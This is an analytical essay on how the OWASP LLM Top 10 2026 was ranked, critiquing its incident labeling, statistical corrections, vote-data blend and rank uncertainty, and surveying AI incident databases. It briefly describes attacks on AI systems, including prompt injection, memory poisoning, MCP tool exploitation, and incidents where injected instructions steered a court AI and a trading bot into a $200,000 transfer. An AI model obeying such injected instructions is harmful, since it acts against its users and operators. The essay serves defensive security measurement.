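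Lambros and Wilson found the security records by searching for AI-related keywords, which also picks up irrelevant software. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search of GitHub's advisories and got 295 results from January 2025 to January 2026. They looked up what each affected package does and found that 35 of the advisories, or 12 percent, concerned packages unrelated to LLMs.

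Lambros and Wilson applied a stricter test by checking whether each record fitted any of the candidate threats, and 2,394 records, or 36 percent, did not. Of the roughly 4,200 that remain, at least 3,900 are security records, which are evidence that a flaw existed but not that anyone was attacked. OWASP therefore overstated the evidence when it announced that the new edition drew on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

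Some flaws may also count more than once. OSV republishes GitHub's advisories, many of which describe flaws that also have CVE numbers. Lambros and Wilson don't say whether they merged duplicates.

They sorted the records into 20 candidate threats. Ten were the entries on the 2025 list. Six were new candidates that OWASP kept off the published list for now. These included persistent memory poisoning, which plants false information in what an agent remembers between sessions, and attacks on tool interfaces that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Another was weaponized abuse, in which someone uses an LLM to harm others. The last four were narrower threats that OWASP folded into broader entries. One was cross-modal safety bypass, an attack that comes through images, audio or video.

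### How the records got their labels

Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, each labeled every record with one of the 20 threats or as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson treated a label as more reliable when all three models agreed on it.

Allowing only one label per record loses information. Shifat and colleagues labeled 100 of their advisories by hand under the 2025 list, with several labels allowed for each, and 37 needed more than one. Supply chain applied to 44 percent of the sample, excessive agency to 20 percent and prompt injection to 18 percent. These threats often occurred together, since an attacker may use prompt injection to steer an agent that has too many permissions. If such a record can have only one label, the count for prompt injection depends on how often the models assign that label instead of another that applies.

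The project's author built an answer key of 1,200 records to measure how often the labels were right. He or she first labeled each record from its text alone, then saw how the three models had voted, and then made a final decision. Lambros and Wilson also checked 323 labels by hand.

These checks estimated the precision for each threat, meaning the share of records filed under it that belong there. Precision was 93 percent for both prompt injection and supply chain, 44 percent for cross-modal bypass, 31 percent for hidden context exposure and 13 percent for vector and embedding weaknesses. The models had trouble with hidden context exposure because attackers often extract an application's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so the same record fits both threats.

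Some of the precision estimates are based on very few checked labels. The estimated precision for "compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion", one of the four narrower threats, was 33 percent, but the reviewers had checked only one label, which was wrong. The calculation starts by treating every precision from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. The one wrong label lowers that average to 33 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 78 percent.

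Even high precision shows only that a label fits the text of the record. If a model labeled the advisory for Cline's unauthorized release as supply chain, the label would be scored as correct, because the reviewer reads the same text. The incident would still not be counted under prompt injection, which helped cause it.

### Correcting the counts

Lambros and Wilson did not rank the threats by raw label counts. They used a measurement-error model, a statistical model that treats each count as a noisy reading of the true number and corrects it for known errors. The correction needs precision and also recall, the share of a threat's true records that the labeling found. In simplified form it is:

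true count = labeled count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the models assign 400 records to a threat with 13 percent precision and 50 percent recall. Then 400 × 0.13 = 52 of the labels are right. Those 52 are half of the records that belong to the threat, so the estimate is 52 ÷ 0.5 = 104. If precision were 20 percent, the estimate would be 160. A threat with an estimate of 130 would rank above this one at 13 percent precision but below it at 20 percent. Many labels have to be checked to tell those two precision levels apart.

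Low precision lowers an estimate in the formula, although Lambros and Wilson write that threats with low precision get "large upward corrections". With 400 labels and 50 percent recall, a threat gets an estimate of 744 if its precision is 93 percent, but 104 if its precision is 13 percent. An estimate exceeds the labeled count only when recall is lower than precision. A threat with 13 percent precision would therefore get an upward correction only if its recall were below 13 percent, and the low recall would be the cause.

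The remark may be a slip in the text, since the paper correctly explains elsewhere that a threat with 30 percent precision looks more common than it is. But if the statistical model did raise estimates because of low precision, it would rank hidden context exposure and cross-modal bypass too high. The code is public, so other researchers can check.

The full model uses ranges instead of single values. It draws a plausible set of true incident rates for all 20 threats, given the counts and the uncertainty about precision and recall, and repeats this 16,000 times. Each draw yields a ranking. A threat's published rank is its median rank across the draws, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of those ranks.

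### The ranks and their intervals

Lambros and Wilson give these figures in their text:

| Threat | Rank by incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 2 | 1–5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | near the top | about 1–6 |
| Weaponized abuse | 8 | 3–15 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 4–18 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 16 | 6–20 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 16 | 6–20 |

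Most of the intervals span ten places or more. Prompt injection's rank of 12th has had the most publicity, but its interval runs from 4th to 18th. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP said that prompt injection would miss the top ten on raw incidents alone. That is the more likely result, but the data don't rule out a place in the top five. Since the labels for prompt injection are 93 percent precise, most of the uncertainty probably comes from recall.

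The data do support some broader distinctions. Sensitive information disclosure is very likely among the most frequently recorded threats, and misinformation ranks well above persistent memory poisoning. The low ranks of memory poisoning and MCP attacks are weaker evidence, because both threats are new and have almost no public incidents yet.

Lambros and Wilson placed three threats by the vote alone: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. The statistical model also ranked them, but nearly all their records came from one of the two groups, security or harm, so the model couldn't estimate recall by checking one group against the other.

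### An answer key from one reviewer

Every correction depends on the answer key, which one person wrote. Lambros and Wilson call this the main limitation of their work. The same person was also the statistical reviewer, a role they say an outsider should fill.

The reviewer's blind labels differed from the models' consensus on about 900 of the 1,200 records (75 percent). After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus on only 553, so they must have switched to the models' answer on at least roughly 350 records. This raised the consensus's measured accuracy from 25 percent under the blind labels to 54 percent under the final labels.

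Some of those switches were probably improvements, since anyone choosing among 20 threats can overlook the best one. But the blind step was meant to keep the models' mistakes out of the key, and it can't do that when the reviewer later adopts the models' label. A second, independent reviewer would show how much of the disagreement came from this reviewer and how much from unclear categories.

Shifat and colleagues did use two annotators, who reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 before discussing their differences (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Their task was easier, with ten threats instead of 20 and only advisories for packages with a confirmed or possible link to LLMs. Still, the result suggests that people can sort such records fairly consistently if they have written instructions.

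### Assumptions in place of measurements

All 323 hand checks were on security records. Lambros and Wilson had no measured precision for harm records, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. They also had no measured recall among harm records for 16 of the 20 threats, and assumed that it averaged about 1 percent.

The simplified formula shows how much the second assumption matters. Ten harm labels with 50 percent precision and 1 percent recall give an estimate of 10 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 incidents, while ten security labels with 93 percent precision and 50 percent recall give about 19. The assumption also puts 90 percent of the probability for harm recall between 0.05 and 2.9 percent. Over that range, the same ten harm labels could represent about 170 to 9,800 incidents. The full model uses all the records together, so its results will differ, but such loose assumptions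 help explain why the rank intervals are so wide.

Misinformation is the threat most exposed to this problem because its high rank, according to Lambros and Wilson, rests on the harm records. Their model includes no uncertainty about what counts as misinformation, so the threat's interval of first to fifth can look more precise than it is.

The categories overlap considerably. Misinformation covers false or misleading output, weaponized abuse covers people using AI to do harm, and cross-modal bypass covers attacks through images, audio or video. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie fits all three. If a classifier tends to file such videos under misinformation, that category rises in the ranking and the other two fall, even though the incidents are the same. Correcting for precision can't solve this, because the reviewer who wrote the answer key had to make the same arbitrary choice.

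### Records that fit none of the threats

The paper gives two accounts of how the classifier handled irrelevant records. In the section on labeling, the three models could label a record "out of scope", and they did so by consensus for 2,394 records. In the section on the later test, the base classifier never used that label and assigned every record to some threat. Most likely, a separate base classifier produced the counts, and the three models' votes were used to check it. The test supports this reading, since it compares the base classifier with those same three models and reports different scores for them. Lambros and Wilson don't say what the base classifier was.

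About 38 percent of the records in the answer key are out of scope, so the base classifier can have labeled at most 62 percent of the key correctly. It put too many records under sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal bypass. Correcting for measured precision should remove most of the excess from sensitive information disclosure, because every irrelevant record that a checker finds there lowers the estimate. The correction is less reliable for misinformation, because nobody measured precision on the harm records behind its high rank.

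The paper's explanation for the 863 records under weaponized abuse also conflicts with its numbers. It attributes the count to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes, the kind of material AIAAIC collects. But there are only 342 harm records, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from the vulnerability databases. Some of those may be ordinary software flaws that the base classifier had to assign to some category.

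Lambros and Wilson describe the 2,394 out-of-scope records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as hiring tools that discriminate and facial recognition that misidentifies people. But at least 2,052 of them are security records, and most of these are more likely to be advisories for software that happens to mention AI.

### The test with four other models

To check whether the incident ranking depended on their choice of classifier, Lambros and Wilson had four language models relabel the records in the answer key. They decided in advance that a model would win only if it beat the base classifier on balanced accuracy and passed a significance test. Balanced accuracy gives rare and common categories equal weight. On this task, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

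| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large | 0.691 |

None of the four won. Using balanced accuracy as the measure probably helped the base classifier, whose worst failing was never recognizing an out-of-scope record. These records make up more than a third of the answer key, but they count as at most one category among many in balanced accuracy. One of the other models recognized 49 percent of them.

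Lambros and Wilson also ranked the threats twice, once by the base classifier's labels and once by the reviewer's final labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order. Replacing the base classifier's labels with Llama's raised the correlation by 0.001, with a 95 percent interval of −0.047 to +0.055, and using Mistral's lowered it by 0.012. When they reweighted the answer key to match the mix of threats in the full collection, the base classifier's correlation rose to 0.971, and the best alternative was statistically tied with it.

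This is good evidence that the incident order doesn't depend much on which of these classifiers sorts the records. A classifier can mislabel many individual records and still get the order roughly right if the large categories stay large.

Lambros and Wilson conclude that "the expert ranking is robust", but the test can't show that because it didn't use the practitioners' vote. Every figure in the test would be the same if the practitioners had voted for the reverse order. The test showed only that the ranking by incident count, which puts prompt injection twelfth, is robust.

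The test also doesn't check much of the method. All the classifiers read the same records, used the same 20 definitions and were scored against the same person's answer key. A flaw in any of these, such as records that lack one kind of attack because the keyword search missed it, would affect all the classifiers alike. Three of the four models, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, had also done the original labeling, and the reviewer had seen their votes before settling the key. That should have given them an advantage, so it doesn't explain why they scored lower than the base classifier.

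The four models that Lambros and Wilson call "frontier" were well behind the frontier by August 2026. Llama 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large date from 2024, and Qwen3 from 2025. A current model might separate the overlapping threats better, or at least recognize more of the irrelevant records.

Other researchers could find out, because Lambros and Wilson have published the whole answer key, with the blind label, the models' consensus and the final decision for each record, and the text of 6,142 of the 6,639 records. Tracing a record to its source is harder, because each has only an internal number and not its original CVE, GitHub, OSV or AIAAIC identifier, so outsiders can't easily count the duplicates or look up what an advisory left out.

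## How the 2026 list combined votes with incidents

The incident ranking had a quarter of the weight in the 2026 list, and a survey had the rest. In the survey, about 29 practitioners scored each of the 20 candidate threats for importance. Lambros and Wilson converted the scores into a median rank for each threat, with an interval around it.

Some of the publicity made the group of voters sound larger than it was. OWASP credited the edition to "hundreds of AI security experts", and the security vendor Invicti's blog post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the vote as the judgment of "hundreds of practitioners". Hundreds of people may have helped to write and review the entries, but few of them answered the survey. The intervals probably reflect how much those voters differed from one another, but they can't show how the voters differed from the practitioners who didn't answer.

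### How far the two rankings agree

Lambros and Wilson compared the vote with the incident ranking using weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A threat adds more to the disagreement the further apart the two rankings place it. For the 17 threats that Lambros and Wilson could measure, kappa was 0.20, which means the two rankings disagreed 80 percent as much as expected by chance. The 90 percent interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, or from 16 percent more disagreement than expected by chance to 57 percent less.

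This interval crosses zero, so the data can't rule out chance-level agreement, but it also includes values that count as moderate on the usual scale. Lambros and Wilson therefore go too far when they write that, with such an interval, "the agreement is weak whatever the point estimate says". Lambros was more accurate in the RockCyber post three weeks after the list came out, where he wrote that the data rule out neither possibility. They do make close agreement, such as a kappa of 0.8, very unlikely.

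Measurement error probably explains part of the low kappa. Random errors as large as those in the incident ranks would pull kappa toward zero even if the true rankings were the same. Voters also judged importance, while the incident model estimates frequency, so the two rankings could differ even if the votes and records were free of error.

### The five largest mismatches

Lambros and Wilson single out five threats that the vote and the incident data placed in different thirds of the ranking more than 83 percent of the time.

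| Threat | Rank by vote (interval) | Rank by incidents (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponized abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two intervals are entirely separate only for prompt injection and misinformation. The evidence that vote and data really disagree is strongest for misinformation, with an estimated probability of 99 percent.

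Memory poisoning and MCP attacks are too new to have much of a public record, so Lambros and Wilson argue that the vote should count for more with such threats if the list is meant to warn people. They think voters ranked weaponized abuse low because most of the incidents involve harm done with an AI system rather than an exploitable weakness in a language model.

The working group kept all six new candidates off the published list, so the blend of votes and incidents could only reorder the ten existing entries. The excluded candidates included memory poisoning and MCP attacks, which voters ranked fourth and seventh. For some threats, this exclusion mattered more than the choice of weights. A rough average of the ranks in the table, with three-quarters of the weight on the vote, gives 7.0 for memory poisoning, 9.25 for MCP attacks and 10.25 for misinformation. Misinformation did worst of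 the three but is seventh on the list.

OWASP may have had a good reason to leave the two out. According to Invicti, it now reserves the LLM list for models that work as components of an application, and covers models that act on their own, with tools and memory, in its separate list for agents. The prompt injection entry now also covers injected text that persists in memory. But a reader who sees only the ten entries can't tell that voters thought memory poisoning was worse than most of them.

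### How the blend works

Votes come as ranks and incidents as rates, so Lambros and Wilson first put both on a common scale. They used z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. A threat's final score is then:

final score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × data score

In an invented example, threat P does well in the vote but has slightly fewer incidents than average, while threat M has many incidents but few votes.

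| | Vote score | Data score | Blend at 75/25 | Blend at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat P | +1.6 | −0.3 | 1.125 | 0.65 |
| Threat M | −0.5 | +1.8 | 0.075 | 0.65 |

At 75/25, P scores 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × (−0.3) = 1.125 and leads easily. The two tie at 50/50, and M would lead with any more weight on the data. Even at 25%, the data lift M just above a third threat with average scores of 0 on both measures, which would beat M on the vote alone.

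The effect of the data's quarter weight also depends on how unevenly incidents are spread. Suppose one of ten threats has 100 incidents and the other nine have 10 each. The threat with 100 incidents gets a data score of +3.0, and the rest get −0.33. After weighting, that gap equals just over three places in the vote. The other nine have the same data score, so their order relative to each other depends only on the vote. If a few threats account for most real incidents, the data will mainly raise those few and have little influence on the rest.

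Lambros and Wilson blended each of the incident model's 16,000 draws with one plausible expert ranking. This gave a range of positions for each threat.

When OWASP folded a narrower threat into a broader entry, the broader entry gained the narrower one's incidents and kept the better of the two vote ranks. Prompt injection now covers cross-modal attacks, so it apparently gained the incidents filed under cross-modal bypass. These included misfiled deepfakes that involved no prompt injection, which may have raised its data score. Its twelfth place dates from before the incidents were added.

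Under the other rule, Lambros and Wilson placed three threats by the vote alone. Giving the vote full weight has the same effect as assuming that each threat's data score would have equaled its vote score. A threat with a vote score of +1 gets a combined score of +1 under this rule, but would have got 0.75 with an average incident record.

### What could justify the weights

The stated reason for the 75/25 split is that the list is built on practitioner consensus, so that consensus should count for more. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgment. They chose a weight for the data large enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and incidents differ widely, but too small to rewrite the list. These reasons concern how they wanted the blend to behave, not how accurate either source is.

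Statisticians have a standard way to combine two measurements of the same quantity, which is to weight each by its reliability:

weight on the vote = error variance of the data ÷ (error variance of the vote + error variance of the data)

The rule would give the vote 75 percent of the weight if the error variance of the data were three times that of the vote. However, it assumes that both sources measure the same thing, that neither is biased and that their errors are unrelated, and all three assumptions are doubtful here. The rule would also give each threat its own weights. The incident data determine the rank of sensitive information disclosure much more precisely than that of MCP attacks, so they should count for more in ranking disclosure. Lambros and Wilson used the same weights for every threat except the three placed by the vote alone.

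OWASP could justify its weights more convincingly by choosing the ones that best predict the following year's losses, as measured by a source that neither ranking used, such as insurance claims. Each edition covers so few threats that it would take many years to tell whether 75/25 predicts better than 60/40.

Because the data and code are public, anyone could recompute the list at a range of weights to see which entries keep their place regardless of the weight chosen. Sensitive information disclosure would probably stay near the top, because it ranks high by both votes and incidents, but misinformation would move a long way.

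### The published order and its tiers

OWASP published the list in early August 2026. Its order follows the three tiers that Lambros and Wilson found.

| Place | Entry | Change from 2025 | Tier | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | none | leading pair | vote and data |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | none | leading pair | vote and data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | up 3 | middle | vote and data |
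| 4 | Supply chain | down 1 | middle | vote and data |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | down 1 | middle | vote only |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | up 4 | tail | vote only |
| 7 | Misinformation | up 2 | tail | vote and data |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | down 1 | tail | vote and data |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | down 1 | tail | vote only |
| 10 | Improper output handling | down 5 | tail | vote and data |

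Unbounded consumption rose furthest on the list by Invicti's own figures, although Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb. Incidents did not directly contribute to that rise, even though this was the first edition to use incident data. The rise may still be justified, because Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, so an attack or a simple loop can exhaust a budget. This is a reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't show how much harm has occurred.

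Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell the furthest even though OWASP broadened the entry. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". The published positions can't confirm this, because all five entries that were below it in 2025 could have moved above it if those threats grew or if voters came to think of output handling as a solved problem. To distinguish these explanations, OWASP would have to publish the voters' scores and ask the same question in the next edition. The 2025 results can't be compared directly with importance scores because that ballot asked people to pick favorites.

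Prompt injection finished in the top three in 99 percent of the draws and sensitive information disclosure in 95 percent. Which of them comes first depends on the method: the blend described above favors prompt injection, while a simpler version that averages ranks, ignoring the size of the gaps between threats, favors sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection's twelfth place by incidents lowers its score a lot when only ranks count, but much less when the calculation uses rates, because a threat with few incidents may be only slightly below average. Lambros and Wilson therefore report the two as joint leaders.

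Prompt injection's 99 percent share of draws was calculated by taking the 29 voters, the incident model and the 75/25 split as given, so it isn't the probability that prompt injection is truly one of the three worst threats. Giving the vote more weight would push the share closer to 100 percent without any new evidence.

Lower on the list, unbounded consumption reached the top five in about a third of the draws. The four entries below it did so in fewer than one in 20, and the draws don't show a clear order among them. Lambros and Wilson present them as an unordered group, but OWASP still numbered them.

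### What statisticians say about uncertain ranks

Lambros and Wilson call the numbering a difference of presentation, but readers treat the numbers as findings. Infosecurity Magazine, for example, described misinformation as a significant mover because it went from ninth to seventh, even though the analysis can't distinguish seventh place from tenth.

Rankings of schools and hospitals have the same problem. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued that such rankings should show the uncertainty in each position, because many of the institutions could not be reliably told apart. When many institutions have nearly the same score, a small error in one score can move that institution many places.

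Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement across Countries*, developed a way to calculate how uncertain a rank is. It compares every pair and counts only the clear differences:

best possible rank = 1 + number of entries clearly above it

worst possible rank = total number of entries − number clearly below it

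Suppose that in a list of ten, eight entries are clearly below prompt injection and none is clearly above it. Prompt injection then ranks first or second. If six entries are clearly above misinformation and none is clearly below it, misinformation ranks between 7th and 10th. If the same is true of the other three entries at the bottom, the four could be in any of 24 orders, and a numbered list shows only one of them.

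The method also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Ten entries make 45 pairs, so if all ten threats were equally bad and each comparison had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, four or five pairs would look clearly different by chance. Mogstad and colleagues adjust for this, so that all the ranges in the list contain the true ranks at once with a chosen level of confidence. Lambros and Wilson's intervals each apply to one threat, so one or two of 17 should miss the true rank even if the model is right.

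When Mogstad and colleagues applied the method, rankings of countries by test scores remained fairly informative, but rankings of American neighborhoods by social mobility became much less so once small areas were included. A ranking's reliability depends on how large the gaps between entries are compared with the errors. On the 2026 list, the gaps are large enough to rank excessive agency above improper output handling, but not misinformation above hidden context exposure.

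### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson gave much the same explanation in their analysis. In the RockCyber post, Lambros instead stressed that prompt injection fits the CVE format badly, so the databases "count a different kind of thing".

Both explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different expectations.

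| Measurement | If defenses explain the low count | If record-keeping explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in companies' private logs | Few | Many more than in public databases |
| Public records for poorly defended applications | Many | Few |
| Public records after a database makes room for prompt injection | Little change | A sharp rise |

Nobody seems to have made these comparisons, and OWASP gives no figures on blocked attacks or defensive spending to support its explanation. There are also reasons to doubt that defenses account for most of the gap. Most of the records describe flaws rather than attacks, and blocking an attack doesn't remove the flaw from a database. SQL injection has had reliable defenses for many years, yet it still came second in MITRE's 2025 Top 25. Extra attention to a threat can also raise its count, because more researchers look for it.

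The defense effect also fits poorly with other remarks by the project's leaders. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, good defenses would be an unlikely reason for successful attacks to be rare. The two views are compatible if attackers often fool the model but the surrounding system keeps them from doing damage. In that case the low count would reflect limits on what the model can do, and it should not reassure a company without such limits. Invicti's conclusion that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working" goes well beyond the evidence.

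Lambros suggests that incidents might also be missing because a model that follows a malicious instruction gives a fluent, confident answer without errors or crashes, which monitoring tools treat as normal. If many attacks go unnoticed, private logs would contain nearly as few of them as public databases do. Only deliberate tests, in which the attackers know what they did, could then reveal the true success rate.

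The voters had a structural reason to rank prompt injection first, although none of this proves that it belongs there. Jason Soroko of Sectigo told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, so every defense lowers the chance of an attack without eliminating it.

### Why misinformation has so many

OWASP treats misinformation as a threat that practitioners underrate. The official document, as quoted by Invicti, warns that a wrong answer becomes a wrong action when it triggers a decision or a tool call, and that "the record says that failure lands more often than the vote assumes". Invicti suggests that voters were thinking of people who trust a chatbot too much rather than agents that act on each other's mistakes. It gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent flaw as critical and wastes three hours of an engineer's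 time.

The incidents behind the high rank seem to differ from what OWASP's entry describes. Lambros and Wilson say the harm records contain a large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. Often, a person set out to deceive others and the AI did what it was asked. OWASP's entry, as Infosecurity Magazine summarizes it, concerns a language model that produces false or unsupported information credible enough to influence a decision. Voters who read that definition would have had no reason to count a faked video of a politician.

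The text of most of the records is public, so reading them could settle much of this. If OWASP is right, many of the records under misinformation will describe wrong answers that people or programs acted on, and misinformation will stay near the top of the list once the deepfakes are removed. If it ranks high only because deepfakes were classified as misinformation, it will fall. For now, the deepfake explanation looks stronger, because it is based on a description of the data, while OWASP's is based on what might happen in agent systems.

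The voters may also have accepted that misinformation is common and ranked it 13th because they thought a typical case does little damage. The incident ranking doesn't include data on losses, so it can't show whether they were right. Lambros and Wilson warn that the 99 percent probability of disagreement doesn't measure how underrated the threat is. They expect better data to change misinformation's position more than any other entry's.

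### Excessive agency and where to spend first

In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said that expert opinion and incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. Lambros and Wilson name sensitive information disclosure instead, and their text gives no incident rank for excessive agency. Its rise to third is still plausible. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, whereas agents with memory, tools and file permissions are now the norm. With more systems exposed, total harm should rise even if each system is no more dangerous than before.

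Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency would make it less capable and less secure. He said, "The cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time it runs. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

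Excessive agency means more agency than the task needs, so a repair agent that has to change code to do its job doesn't have too much just because it's allowed to. It could also make its changes in a test copy, with a person approving their release. Maccherone's objection is more persuasive as a point about lost work. Restrictions prevent some useful work along with the harm, and a ranking of threats doesn't weigh one against the other. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth gave the best reply about control, which was that an agent's permissions can be predictable even if its behavior isn't. An agent that can reach only one record can't leak the whole database, even if it is fooled.

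Wilson recommends similar limits, which Constantin (2026) lists as read-only tools, requests made under the user's own restricted identity, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. She also points out that Wilson is both a leader of the OWASP project and chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. His employer's interest is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell security, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

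Lambros advises spending first where the vote and the incident record agree, which on the 2026 figures means sensitive information disclosure. This protects against spending on a threat that only one flawed source supports. But it gives new threats such as memory poisoning the lowest priority, which conflicts with Lambros and Wilson's own argument that expert opinion should guide the ranking where no record exists yet.

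For many companies, the order of the threats may matter less than it seems, because the same control often works against several of them. Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do through prompt injection, what an agent can damage by mistake, and how far a false answer can spread into other systems. Lambros argues that limiting what a model can reach is worthwhile whether prompt injection is really the first threat or the twelfth.

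## What AI incident databases record and miss

Only 342 of the 6,639 records behind the 2026 list, all from AIAAIC, described harm done with AI. Several other organizations collect such reports, some on a much larger scale, so later editions could use more sources. How well such counts support a ranking depends on how each organization collects its reports.

### How an event gets in

Human editors review every submission to the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual harm or a credible near miss, and adequate public evidence. An event doesn't qualify if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

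Under the guide, editors normally leave out attack demonstrations that hurt nobody, and they count a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. By the same reasoning, a prompt injection that an application's own filter stops would not count. Because the database leaves out these blocked attacks, it can't be used to check OWASP's claim that strong defenses explain the low count for prompt injection.

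The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick out AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its monitor listed about 19,565 in early December 2026, while the numbering at the AI Incident Database had passed 1,670 by the fall. Much of the difference probably comes from their thresholds for inclusion. The monitor recently listed a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company, which alleges that OpenAI used Icecat's product database to train ChatGPT. At the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor tell their editors not to treat something as an incident merely because somebody collected data for AI training.

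MITRE has run a separate scheme since 2024 in which companies confidentially report attacks on their AI systems and a limited group of members sees anonymized versions. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

| Source | How an event gets in | Who classifies it | What one entry is |
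|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports that pass an editor's review | Editors | An event or a connected episode |
| AIAAIC | Public reports | Editors and volunteers | An incident or controversy |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Software | An event, with one or more articles |
| MIT tracker | Taken from the AI Incident Database | A language model | Same as the AI Incident Database |
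| MITRE's sharing scheme | Confidential reports from companies | MITRE and its members | A reported attack or failure |

### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database groups all reports of an event under one entry, as it did with the Cline case. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the event joins the same entry. In September 2024 the database had more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, or about four each, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure publicity.

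Deciding where one event stops and another starts is harder. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the database added from May through July 2026. One entry covers a network of investment scams that used 15,500 web domains. Another covers Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Two delivery robots that hit Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate entries. Editors may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, split it up where they can document separate victims or dates, or do both. This makes sense in an archive, where people look up cases, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of harm.

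### How the leading category changes

Atherton sorted the 148 new entries into ten groups. The largest was scams and impersonation with 27, followed by political influence operations with 25, errors in legal and other formal records with 19, and robots and vehicles with 18. The group for AI agents and cybersecurity had 11. Judging by their titles, at least two of them involved prompt injection. One was a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition, apparently meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Another was a message in Morse code that reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

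MIT classifies the same database as a whole, and its three most common categories are different: discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and failures and limitations of AI systems. Some of the difference may arise because Atherton covered only three months, but some clearly comes from the definitions. MIT puts both scams and political influence campaigns under malicious actors, so Atherton's two largest groups would mostly merge.

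This is directly relevant to the dispute over misinformation, which ranked second by incidents in Lambros and Wilson's analysis. MIT also has a misinformation category, but it covers only false information that nobody spread as part of a deliberate campaign, and it isn't among the three most common categories.

A single editor's research interests can have an even larger effect. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backward in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, and 14 of those are in the political group. Without those 14, the group would have 11 entries and would drop from second place to a tie for sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of frequency.

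### MIT's test of language models as classifiers

Few projects have time to sort thousands of incidents by hand, so the quality of automated labels matters. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a small test of such labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and classified them by severity of harm, cause, broad category (such as malicious actors), narrower subcategory, and risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. MIT compared these with the answers of eight language models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

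The two reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels.

| Classification | How the models compared with the agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Several matched or beat it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so by the most |
| Cause | All eight beat it comfortably |
| Broad category | Most were close to it; Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
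| Subcategory | Some fell short, by about one incident in ten |
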